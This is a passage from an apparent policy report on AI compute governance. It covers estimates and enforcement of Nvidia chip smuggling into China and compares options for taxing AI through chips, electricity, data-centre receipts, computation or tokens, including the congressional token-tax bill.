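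Allied governments objected most strongly to the AI Diffusion Rule. Its list of 18 favoured partners included only ten of the European Union's 27 members, and the European Commission complained that the others would have restricted access to chips. Nvidia and other American companies argued that the limits would drive customers to foreign rivals. When BIS abandoned the rule, it said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

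Some of the conditions have returned in individual agreements. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) finds that the Trump administration has applied many of the same security and customer checks case by case, for instance by authorising chips for certain Middle Eastern countries under "rigorous security and reporting requirements". This lets the United States adjust the terms for each buyer, but a government planning a national data centre has to negotiate its access with Washington, and the terms may change before the building is finished.

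A Malaysian official could reasonably ask why the US government should decide whom a Malaysian company may serve from a building in Malaysia. The US answer is that Kelana accepted US conditions when it bought chips made with US technology. But Kelana bought its chips in 2025, and BIS added the remote-access condition in 2026. Providers that fear more such changes have a reason to buy from other suppliers when they can, even if those suppliers' chips perform somewhat worse.

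## How chips and computing time reach buyers the rules exclude

A Chinese company that can't order advanced chips from Nvidia can buy smuggled ones, have a foreign subsidiary buy them, or rent them from a data centre abroad. Smuggling was always illegal, but the licence rules didn't cover subsidiaries until November 2023 or large rentals until November 2026. The three routes differ in size as well as in law, but Senator Tim Scott grouped them together when he opened a hearing in December 2026, speaking of "chip smuggling, third country intermediaries, and remote access workarounds" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

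*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of compute are available to China through all channels, including domestic production, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The central estimate is about 14% of the world total, while Chinese companies openly own about 5%.

### Estimates of smuggling

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), contains the best-known early estimate of chip smuggling into China. It estimates that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Sellers legally delivered roughly a million Nvidia chips to China that year, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*,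 but most were weaker versions made to comply with the controls. At the median, smuggling would have supplied about 10% of the training compute that China acquired in 2024, though CNAS gives a range of 1% to 40%.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) sets its own estimate beside two others:

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
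| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

The two later estimates differ more in computing power than in the number of chips, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's B200s, each with more than twice the computing power of an H100. The three estimates are not fully independent, since ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI adapted part of the CNAS method.

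Epoch AI made two estimates of the number of chips diverted to China. For the first, based on exports, it added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, reduced the total to allow for false claims and chips that never arrived, and then scaled it up for undetected cases. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. For the second, based on sales in China, it multiplied the likely number of grey-market sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), and added an allowance for buyers who import chips directly. This gave about 700,000. The published estimate combines the two, with more weight on the first.

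The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes about 25%, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. If the known cases actually brought 130,000 H100-equivalents into China, the true total would be about 160,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 520,000 at 25% and 1.3 million at 10%.

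Even the total for known cases is uncertain. Two of them, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents, and no court has tried either. The closest to an official figure is the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case, but that is the value sent to an intermediary. Epoch AI notes that the original indictment specifies only $510 million of servers reaching China, although prosecutors say most of the intermediary's orders ended up there.

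Customs records offer a way to check smuggling estimates without relying on prosecutions. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the price per unit of computing power in the Super Micro case, that would buy around 180,000 H100-equivalents, so over a quarter of the median estimate would have passed through Malaysia alone. Some of the gap may be innocent, for example if the two customs services classify the same goods differently.

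Tracing individual shipments finds far less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used trade and company records to identify 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. It also found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought for $1.7 million.

### Subsidiaries and rentals

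Purchases by foreign subsidiaries are the hardest channel to estimate. ChinaTalk divides China's compute into legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and remote access, so chips that a subsidiary bought and kept in, say, Malaysia have no category of their own.

China probably gets more compute by renting chips remotely than by smuggling them. ChinaTalk finds that domestic chips and remote access supply most of China's compute. Epoch AI's numbers imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories by the end of 2025, and the median estimate for smuggling adds 660,000. If the total is 2.8 million, subtracting these leaves a rough figure of a little over 900,000 for rentals. This calculation mixes two studies with different methods, and ChinaTalk's range for the total would put rentals anywhere from almost nothing to about 2.9 million.

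*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are commercially available to rent. This is an upper limit on how much Chinese companies could be renting, but it is too high to narrow estimates of how much they do rent.

### The main cases

In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an employee and an outside broker with conspiring to divert the $2.5 billion of servers. The co-founder and the broker pleaded not guilty in April, but the broker signed a plea agreement in September (Farrell, 2026, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*). On 8 December prosecutors added a Chinese electronics executive, who allegedly financed purchases and used his companies to hide the real customers. He faces up to 30 years in prison. The co-founder is awaiting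 trial, while the employee and the executive are fugitives (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*).

The new indictment also alleges that the men diverted servers for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and its customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The indictment charges the three men but not Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Epoch AI had treated Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases, so its list counts servers twice if any were involved in both.

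Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and late 2025. Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so could be in China or in buildings Nvidia didn't see. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none reached China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of its chips, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). At the same hearing, he publicly acknowledged for the first time that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China.

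Some of the chips that Megaspeed kept may have served Chinese customers without breaking the rules of the time. Cherney of Reuters, citing an October 2025 New York Times investigation, reported that customers in China appeared to be using Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia and Indonesia remotely.

Typical cases are smaller. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with trying to send restricted chips from a California hardware company to China through Thailand, according to MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026). BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes what appears to be the same case as an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million. A case against a company called Hao Global involved 1,776 H100s, one of the few quantities to come from a plea deal. Those chips account for less than 1% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list.

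### Enforcement

The Megaspeed investigation gives some idea of how quickly the US government can act. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). In June 2025 federal agents inspected Megaspeed in person, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. Charges that mention Megaspeed followed 18 months later. A leading chip stays useful at the frontier for roughly four years, and an investigation this long takes up a large part of that time.

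Nvidia says its ban on sales to Megaspeed was voluntary. BIS can require a company to get a licence to supply a particular customer by sending it an "is informed" letter, but Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed (Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Megaspeed wasn't on the Entity List either when Nvidia said this in November 2026. If that account is right, the government suspected a major buyer for about a year without using either of its quickest tools. Some former Commerce officials allege more broadly in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* that the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling.

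Penalties are rising and Congress is considering higher fines, but the government has cut back training and outreach for exporters, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* reports that members of both parties have objected to proposed cuts to BIS's budget. Larger fines may make established exporters more careful, but the government still needs people to find smugglers.

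Smuggling is profitable enough to tempt people despite the risk. Epoch AI puts resale prices in China at roughly 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If a smuggler paid $136 million for 4,000 H100s, the price of Larkfield's cluster, and resold them at 1.5 times that price, he would break even if the authorities seized a third of the chips. At twice the price, he would break even if they seized half. Other costs would lower these break-even rates. Prison is a stronger deterrent than losing the goods, but only for people the United States can arrest.

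Selling restricted chips is legal in China, so the best chance of enforcement is in the countries they pass through. Singapore's police are investigating Megaspeed for suspected breaches of local law. An earlier inquiry there into server shipments began with an anonymous tip and concerned fraud, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). Singapore said it was acting independently and that the case wasn't directly tied to US export controls. Singapore can punish a buyer who lied to a supplier, but that doesn't give the US government a say in which cases it pursues.

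### Whether the controls still limit China

A critic could fairly say that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents show the rules have failed. That is about as much computing power as xAI had at the end of 2025. If the owners could bring the chips together, they would have enough for six clusters, each able to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. At the top of Epoch AI's range, smuggled chips would make up most of the compute in China.

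Smuggled chips can also be better value than legal ones. China had bought almost $18 billion of weakened H20 chips before the United States imposed a new licence requirement on them in April 2025. Epoch AI counts these as about 220,000 H100-equivalents, which works out to about $82,000 per H100-equivalent. Over the next few months, while the requirement was in force, smugglers reportedly sold more than $1 billion of stronger chips, about 44,000 H100-equivalents at $23,000 each. The comparison ignores memory, which matters for running models, but it helps explain why buyers accept the mark-up and the legal risk to their suppliers.

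The argument that the controls still work rests on price and quantity. Buyers who pay 1.5 to 2 times the normal price get half to two-thirds as many chips for the same money, usually without the maker's support. They would not pay that if they could easily get enough chips legally. Domestic production can't fill the gap soon, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Moonshot reportedly expects delays if it loses overseas chips, which also suggests that its supply is already tight.

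Both arguments can be right because they assume different aims. The controls are too leaky to stop every Chinese developer from training a leading model, since one well-funded company needs only a fraction of the compute that already gets through. But they have probably helped keep China's total compute well below America's. China has about a seventh of the world's compute, even with smuggling and rentals included. The size of the controls' effect is unknown because no one knows how much compute China would have had without them.

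Better figures could narrow the disagreement. The most useful price data would be the mark-up on the B200, which is too powerful to qualify for the policy that lets some H200s into China. If the mark-up fell while the number of B200s in China rose, smuggling would be getting easier. Falling prices alone would prove little, because buyers might have switched to legal H200s. For rentals, the licence applications due by February 2027 should give BIS its first count of large Chinese customers at foreign data centres, though the count will exclude those who stay below 12 million TPP.

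The smuggling estimates depend most on the detection rate, which inspectors could measure. About 37% of Megaspeed's imported chips were missing from Nvidia's count, but this was one company that investigators already suspected. If inspectors counted chips at randomly chosen foreign data centres, they could estimate the missing share across the market and compare it with known cases.

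## Choosing what to tax: chips, data centres, computation or tokens

A government that could find every chip would still have to decide what to tax. It could tax the chips, the data centres that house them, the calculations the chips perform or the output an AI company sells. Each option would require a different company to file the return and would give that company a different reason to change its behaviour.

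### What the tax is for

The most common aim of taxing AI is to raise revenue. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, so if AI replaces workers, the government will lose income just as more people need its help. A second aim is to make data centres pay for the costs they impose on their neighbours. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives the example of an Ohio utility that told households to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Some people want a tax to slow AI down, and others want it to fund oversight, since regulators often can't match the salaries that AI companies offer technical staff.

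Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax that slows AI down shrinks its own base. Osier rents about 35 million chip-hours a year from Larkfield at $2 each. A tax of 20 cents per chip-hour would raise $7 million if Osier went on renting the same amount. A tax of $2 would double the price, and if Osier then cut its use by 90%, it would also raise $7 million. Either tax could fund the same retraining, but only the higher one would do much to slow Osier's use of AI. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, called in an op-ed for a tax that would both slow job losses and fund a public jobs programme.

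Funding oversight conflicts least with the other aims because it needs little money. New York's new AI office, for example, will charge the companies it supervises for its running costs.

The table applies sample tax rates to Larkfield's cluster and does not address which country would collect the tax. In this example, Osier runs a model on the chips and sells $150 million of tokens a year. Tokens are the short pieces of text or other data that a model reads and writes, and AI companies commonly bill by the token.

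| Tax base | Who files | Proof of the amount | Sample rate | Annual tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | Larkfield's subsidiary, as owner | Purchase invoices | 2% of purchase price | $2.7 million |
| Electricity | Whoever pays the power bill | The meter | 1.1 cents per kWh | $0.8 million |
| Data-centre receipts | The operator | Rental contracts and accounts | 3% | $2.1 million |
| Computation | The operator | Chip-hours and performance logs | $42,000 per 10²⁴ FLOP | $2.1 million |
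| Tokens | Osier, as seller | Customers' bills | 2% of sales | $3 million |

The electricity rate is Virginia's. The rates for receipts and tokens follow proposals in Congress, and the other two are invented.

### Chips owned

A chip tax would give a government steady revenue, because Larkfield would owe the same amount in a bad year as in a good one. Five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, so most of the money would come from a few tax returns. The tax office could check those returns against a register of chips.

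The chips are hard to value, however. A tax on purchase price treats a four-year-old chip as if it were new, though it is worth much less, so owners would scrap old chips early. A tax on current value avoids this but requires a new valuation every year. Total processing performance (TPP) is easier to check than value, but chips keep getting cheaper for the same performance. If the price per unit of TPP halved, a fixed charge per unit would take twice as large a share of a new chip's price.

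Larkfield would also pay as much for idle chips as for busy ones, so the tax would discourage companies from buying chips but not from using the ones they own. A government could instead collect the tax once, when the chips are imported or exported, which is one of Ramzanali's 34 options. Customs officers already collect such charges, but a tax at the border would miss all the chips that companies have already installed.

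### Electricity

Virginia has the first statewide US tax aimed specifically at data centres' electricity, according to Taylor's *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (2026). The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 until July 2028. It covers data centres with equipment for at least one megawatt of power and cooling, but not sites that mainly provide internet access or communications. Whoever holds the electricity account owes the tax, and the supplier lists it separately on the bill. Operators also owe the tax on power they generate themselves, which, the Uptime Institute notes, prevents them from avoiding it by installing their own generators.

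Running at 8 megawatts all year, Larkfield's cluster would use about 70 million kilowatt-hours and owe roughly $770,000 in tax. That is 2.2 cents per chip-hour, about 1% of what Osier pays, so the tax would probably have little effect on how Osier uses the chips.

The state can keep at most $600 million a year for its general fund and must refund the rest, minus administrative costs, to the operators. It reaches that limit when data centres use about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours. If they used 70 billion, the state would collect $770 million and return about $170 million, lowering the effective rate to roughly 0.86 cents per kilowatt-hour. *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates* (Yancey, 2026) warns that the tax could give Virginia a reason to want more data centres, because the revenue helps lower health insurance rates for 200,000 residents. The cap limits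 this incentive, because once the state reaches it, new data centres add nothing to the general fund through this tax.

Electricity is easy to measure, but a meter can't separate AI from other computing. Faivre and Cen ask whether the power behind a search engine counts as AI-related if its results later become training data. If a new chip does twice as much work per kilowatt-hour, an electricity tax on each piece of work also halves. That is reasonable if the tax is meant to cover strain on the grid, which depends on power use, but it makes electricity a poor measure of lost wages.

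Data centres cause some of the strain by reserving power they don't use, because utilities build for the expected demand and may recover the cost from other customers. Faivre and Cen suggest that a tax on reserved capacity would encourage steadier demand. Ohio already does something similar through its electricity prices, requiring large data centres to pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years. If the rule applied to a site of Larkfield's size, and Larkfield reserved 8 megawatts in Ohio but used 5, it would pay for 6.8.

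Two members of Congress have proposed national taxes based at least partly on data centres' energy use. Representative Andrea Salinas introduced a bill in August 2026 to tax data centres above one megawatt 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, and projects that it would raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. That implies 176 billion taxable kilowatt-hours a year. Senator Elizabeth Warren called in an op-ed for a tax on AI companies, based partly on their data centres' energy use, with the proceeds going to workers. The advocacy group Independent Women objects in *Why We Don't Need to Tax AI* (2026) that she did not explain how the money would reach families.

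### Data-centre receipts

Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, would tax the gross receipts of US data centres. *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), published in August by the committee's Democratic staff, describes a tax at "a low single-digit rate". The company that operates the data centre and can sell its services would pay. Internet infrastructure, small local operators and small in-house IT departments would be exempt, with some exceptions. All but the largest companies would get a reduction for equipment they installed before 2024. If such equipment made up 20% of a site's assets by original cost, the tax would fall by 20%.

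A company that uses its own data centre has no rental receipts to report, and one that rents to an affiliate can charge too little. For the largest companies, the proposal would therefore set a minimum figure based on costs plus a profit margin, and tax either that figure or the actual receipts, whichever was higher. If Larkfield charged a sister company only $10 million a year for its cluster, a 3% tax on the receipts would come to $300,000. With a minimum made up of the annual $34 million write-off, the $15 million fee for space and power, and a 20% margin on both, the taxable amount would be $58.8 million and the tax about $1.8 million.

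The minimum would apply to operators with more than, say, $25 billion of data-centre assets. It would also apply to sites where a single customer uses more than half the capacity and spends at least $2 billion a year on such services. Larkfield is far below both figures, so it could still underprice its rentals to an affiliate unless other rules stopped it.

A tax on receipts also ignores costs. Michel (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that it could take more than 100% of a company's profit. On Larkfield's present figures, the $2.1 million tax would be 10% of the $21 million profit. If rents fell so that receipts were $50 million, the profit would be only $1 million and the tax $1.5 million. Michel's warning is therefore realistic for a business with thin margins. But receipts are harder to hide than profits, which a company can reduce with interest payments or fees to its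 own affiliates.

The white paper leaves open how to treat foreign data centres that serve American customers, but it would tax services that data centres in space sell to those customers. The staff asked for comments by 31 August and planned to publish draft legislation in the autumn.

### Tax breaks that work the other way

Governments also subsidise the data centres they tax. Virginia kept its sales tax exemption for them when it introduced the electricity tax. At a sales tax rate of 5%, an exemption would save Larkfield $6.8 million on its chips, almost nine times its annual electricity tax. Fortune (2026) reported that, during the dispute over the exemption, an industry group said ending it would "effectively halt investment", and that the governor was wary of breaking commitments to companies that had already invested.

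The main federal tax break lets companies deduct the cost of equipment from their taxable profits sooner. They normally spread the deduction over several years, but under a law passed in July 2025 they can deduct the full cost of data-centre equipment immediately (AI Now Institute's *Repeal or Roll Back Federal Tax Incentives and Subsidies*). If Larkfield paid the 21% US corporate tax and had enough profit to use the deduction, it would save $28.6 million in the first year instead of $7.1 million in each of four years. The total is the same, but having the money sooner is worth about $3 million, or just over 2% of the chips' price, to a company that expects an 8% return.

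Wyden's proposal and a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July would both end immediate deductions for new data centres. Wyden's would also exclude new data centres from a tax break for investing in poor areas and from favourable treatment of rents paid to property trusts. The Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?* argues that immediate deduction is not a special favour, because companies deduct the money when they spend it. That is a fair defence of the rule for business in general, but when companies can also deduct interest, immediate deduction can turn the tax on a debt-financed investment into a subsidy.

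According to Leddy, analysts at the same think tank warned in an August blog post that removing the deduction might push construction overseas. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute also worries about losing data centres to other countries, but he would start by ending all the subsidies because he expects demand to be enough to get American data centres built without them. Ending a subsidy may be the easiest way to raise money from the industry, since the government wouldn't have to measure anything new.

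Existing profit taxes collect little from AI companies. According to Ramzanali, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Those tax breaks apply to all of the companies' business, so only part of the $75 billion is a subsidy for AI.

### Operations performed

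A tax on computation would come closest to taxing AI work itself. Larkfield's cluster, running all year at 40% of its 16-bit peak, performs about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At $42,000 per 10²⁴ FLOP, the tax would be $2.1 million, including about $500,000 for the 90-day training run.

But there is no meter for FLOP. A cloud provider can calculate only an upper limit from chip-hours, and would need performance logs and the precision of the calculations to find the actual amount. An auditor who assumed 16-bit precision for a job run at 8-bit would count only about half the operations. Governments would therefore probably tax chip-hours, perhaps weighted by each chip's TPP. Companies that run their own chips would have to supply the logs.

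Developers would respond to a compute tax by looking for methods that need fewer operations, which they already have reason to do. Gordon and Patel object that a compute tax on training discourages the work that makes models better, and that its base shrinks as training becomes more efficient. For people who want slower development, discouraging that work is the purpose of the tax. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Albrecht similarly calls the tax sensible for people who simply want less AI, but about as bad as a tax can be by the usual standards of public finance.

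### The case for taxing final consumption

Those standards come from optimal tax theory, the study of how to raise money while distorting people's choices as little as possible. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) applies the theory to an economy in which machines gradually take over human work.

Their argument starts with the limits of taxing wages. In their model, the most that a government can raise from labour, as a share of the economy, is:

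maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = L ÷ (1 + ε × L)

Here L is labour's share of national income and ε measures how strongly people cut back their work when taxes rise. If L is two-thirds and ε is 0.5, labour taxes can raise at most half of GDP. If L falls to a tenth, they can raise less than 10%. American taxes currently come to about 25% of GDP. With the same ε, labour taxes alone could not raise that much once L fell below about 29%.

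Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax what people spend. A permanent consumption tax of 25% has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages and on the wealth people already own, because either way the money buys 20% less. The consumption tax also leaves the return on saving unchanged. Someone who saves $100 at 5% interest can buy 5% more next year, since the same tax applies in both years. A 20% tax on the interest would cut that to 4%. The consumption tax would have to be about 37.5% to replace all existing US taxes.

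Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens that consumers buy but exempt those that businesses use, because taxing business inputs can lead firms to choose less efficient methods. Suppose a hospital can get a scan read with $10 of computing or $10.50 of staff time. A 10% tax raises the cost of computing to $11, so the hospital uses its staff. Reading the scan then takes 50 cents more in resources, and the government collects nothing. Taxing the patient's final bill would raise money without affecting how the hospital reads scans. Korinek and Lockwood would also generally leave chips untaxed because chips are capital, and taxing capital discourages investment.

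They make an exception for rents, meaning profits above what it takes to make an investment worthwhile. If a chip designer earns such profits because it has few competitors, a government can tax them without reducing the supply of chips. But these profits are hard to tell apart from a fair reward for an earlier risk. Taxes on capital can also supplement taxes on consumption if a government can't raise enough from consumption alone.

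The advice changes only if AI systems produce most of the economy's output and use most of it for purposes other than human consumption. A tax on human spending would then miss most of the economy, so the government would have to tax the AI systems' capital, including chips. A higher tax gives people more now but leaves less capital to grow. In Korinek and Lockwood's simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. If capital grows fast and the model uses different assumptions about people's willingness to wait, the best rate is about 11%.

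Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, doubts that taxing capital is as radical as it sounds. Most countries already tax dividends, interest and corporate profits, and Weinzierl argues that such taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate, which may outweigh the lost investment. Weinzierl also asks why AI systems that humans no longer controlled would let anyone tax them. Korinek and Lockwood don't address this question because they assume in their model that the government can still collect taxes.

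Gordon and Patel favour stronger taxes on capital income now, rather than waiting for the extreme case, because much of the gain from AI will probably go to owners of capital. They cite a study in which AI growth reduces projected US federal debt by 39 to 49 percentage points of GDP over three decades. Debt is currently projected to reach 175% of GDP in 2056, so even the larger reduction would leave it near 126%. They warn that a narrow tax on AI could create the illusion that lawmakers had solved the problem.

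People who want to protect jobs may also reject the hospital example, because they want the staff to stay employed. Korinek and Lockwood accept part of this objection. They argue that when it is costly to compensate displaced workers through taxes and benefits, a tax on technology that replaces them can steer companies towards tools that make workers more productive, but only while human labour still has substantial value. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* replies that AI replaces workers in some tasks and helps them in others, in ways nobody can predict, so a government would struggle to know what to discourage.

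The argument against taxing inputs is persuasive when the aim is to raise general revenue. It is much weaker against a tax that charges data centres for harm to their neighbours, because that harm does not depend on whether a data centre serves businesses or consumers. Korinek and Lockwood do not analyse such a tax, although they accept the general case for taxing harms of this kind.

### Tokens and the three audits

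*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) follows Korinek and Lockwood in taxing only final consumption. Its token tax would be a percentage of what the AI company bills customers for using its model. If a customer's tokens cost $1 and the rate is 10%, the company owes the government 10 cents. Small companies would be exempt.

Their main argument against a FLOP tax is that it falls as models become more efficient, even if they replace just as much human work. Suppose a model performs F operations to write 1,000 tokens of website code, and the company then improves it so that the same code takes only F/2. The FLOP tax on that code falls by half, while a token tax stays the same.

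This holds for a fixed charge per token, but Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage of the price. If competition made the company pass on its savings and halve the price, the token tax would halve too. Token counts can also change when the value of the work does not. A model that reasons for longer uses more tokens to reach the same answer, and the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than another.

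AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers, as Casar notes. A tax office can't simply trust those counts, because a company could charge customers for one number and report a smaller one. Irwin and colleagues would have the cloud provider that runs the model check the count in up to three stages:

1. The provider compares the reported number of tokens with its own logs, without looking inside the model.
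2. If that fails, the government charges for the typical number of tokens that this kind of model uses. Norway has used a similar method, called a norm tax, against tax evasion.
3. If the typical number can't settle the bill either, the company must show independent auditors how the model produced its output.

At present only the third stage would work, and companies would resist it to protect their trade secrets. The first stage has several unsolved problems. Many models write long reasoning that neither the customer nor an outside auditor sees, and these hidden tokens count towards usage. A company can also divide the same text into tokens in more than one valid way, or secretly substitute a cheaper model for the one it claims to use. Irwin and colleagues suggest research into hidden marks in the output, secure hardware that counts tokens as the model produces them, and ways of estimating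 hidden reasoning from the question and answer.

The second stage limits cheating but does not end it. Suppose the norm is 1,000 tokens per answer and a model uses 3,000. The company could report 1,000 without attracting attention and avoid two-thirds of the tax. A company whose model used only 600 might have to pay for 1,000.

Models that companies run in-house are even harder to tax. If a bank downloads an open model and runs it on its own chips, it sells no tokens, sends no bills and has no cloud provider to check its figures. Irwin and colleagues propose looking for such use through an international register of chips and monitoring built into the hardware. A token tax could therefore need the same information about chips as a chip tax.

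The exemption for businesses also weakens the tax as a response to unemployment. A company that replaced its call centre with a chatbot from an AI supplier would pay no token tax on it. The tax might raise money for the people who lost their jobs, but it would not discourage companies from replacing them.

To answer the objection that the tax would hold back innovation, Irwin and colleagues suggest that governments phase it in only once AI profits become very large. They also think the revenue that governments could lose justifies the administrative cost. The cost may prove worthwhile after mass unemployment, but that is a weak reason to build three layers of audit now. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, head of the think tank American Action Forum, doubts that officials could define the unit and asks how anyone would identify one token (Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* (2026)).

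### The token-tax bill in Congress

Casar and two other House Democrats introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 6 August, and the House referred it to two committees. It would tax large AI companies on tokens or revenue, whichever gives the higher figure. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the rates start at 2% for tokens and 3% for revenue when unemployment is 5% or less, and rise with unemployment. The money would pay for jobs in areas such as housing construction, infrastructure and child care.

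PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, explains the two calculations. The first is based on the market value of all the tokens a company processes. The second is based on what customers pay for its AI services, plus certain dealings with related companies. At the starting rates, a company with $1 billion of revenue would owe $30 million under the second calculation. The first would produce a larger amount only if the company's tokens were worth more than $1.5 billion, for example because it gave many of them away. For most companies that charge for their models, the tax would therefore work as a revenue tax, which accountants can check without counting tokens.

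Unlike the design of Irwin and colleagues, the bill also taxes sales to businesses. This fits its aim of discouraging companies from replacing workers, but Korinek and Lockwood's objection to taxing inputs applies in full. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, the company deploying the model would pay the tax if it used the model to cut workforce costs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026)). The bank with its own chips would owe tax if it dismissed staff because of the model, but probably not if it used the model to avoid hiring more, and a tax inspector would struggle to prove which had happened.

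Linking the tax rate to unemployment would bring in more money when more people needed jobs. But unemployment also rises in ordinary recessions, so the rate could go up even when AI hadn't caused the job losses.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that would instead give the public shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI through a one-time 50% tax on the companies. Korinek and Lockwood see some merit in public shareholdings generally, because the shares rise in value if AI transforms the economy, and because the government doesn't need to count chips or tokens. But after a compulsory 50% levy, investors may fear that the government will impose another.

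The token-tax bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. They may have a better chance then, because Democrats have won back both the House and the Senate. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass major tax legislation by a simple majority, whereas most other bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Some Republicans may also be open to the idea. Senator Josh Hawley called the push to tax AI companies "not bad", according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*. President Trump could veto any of these taxes, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

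## Collecting the tax when chips, owners and users are in different countries

A government can tax AI compute when the chips, their owner or the customer is in its country. Suppose Larkfield is American, its 4,000 chips are in Norway, and Osier, which rents them for $70 million a year, is Brazilian. Larkfield's subsidiary in low-tax country D still holds title to the chips.

### Location, owner or customer

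Norway can tax the chips or the power they use, and it can cut off the electricity if nobody pays. A 2% tax on the chips' purchase price would bring in $2.7 million a year. Norway already taxes the power, at a general rate of about 1.3 euro cents per kilowatt-hour (Ilieva, 2025, *European Direct Taxation of AI Data Mining Centres, or the Lack Thereof*). Data centres have paid that rate since Norway withdrew their reduced rate in 2023. On the cluster's 70 million kilowatt-hours, the tax comes to about €900,000.

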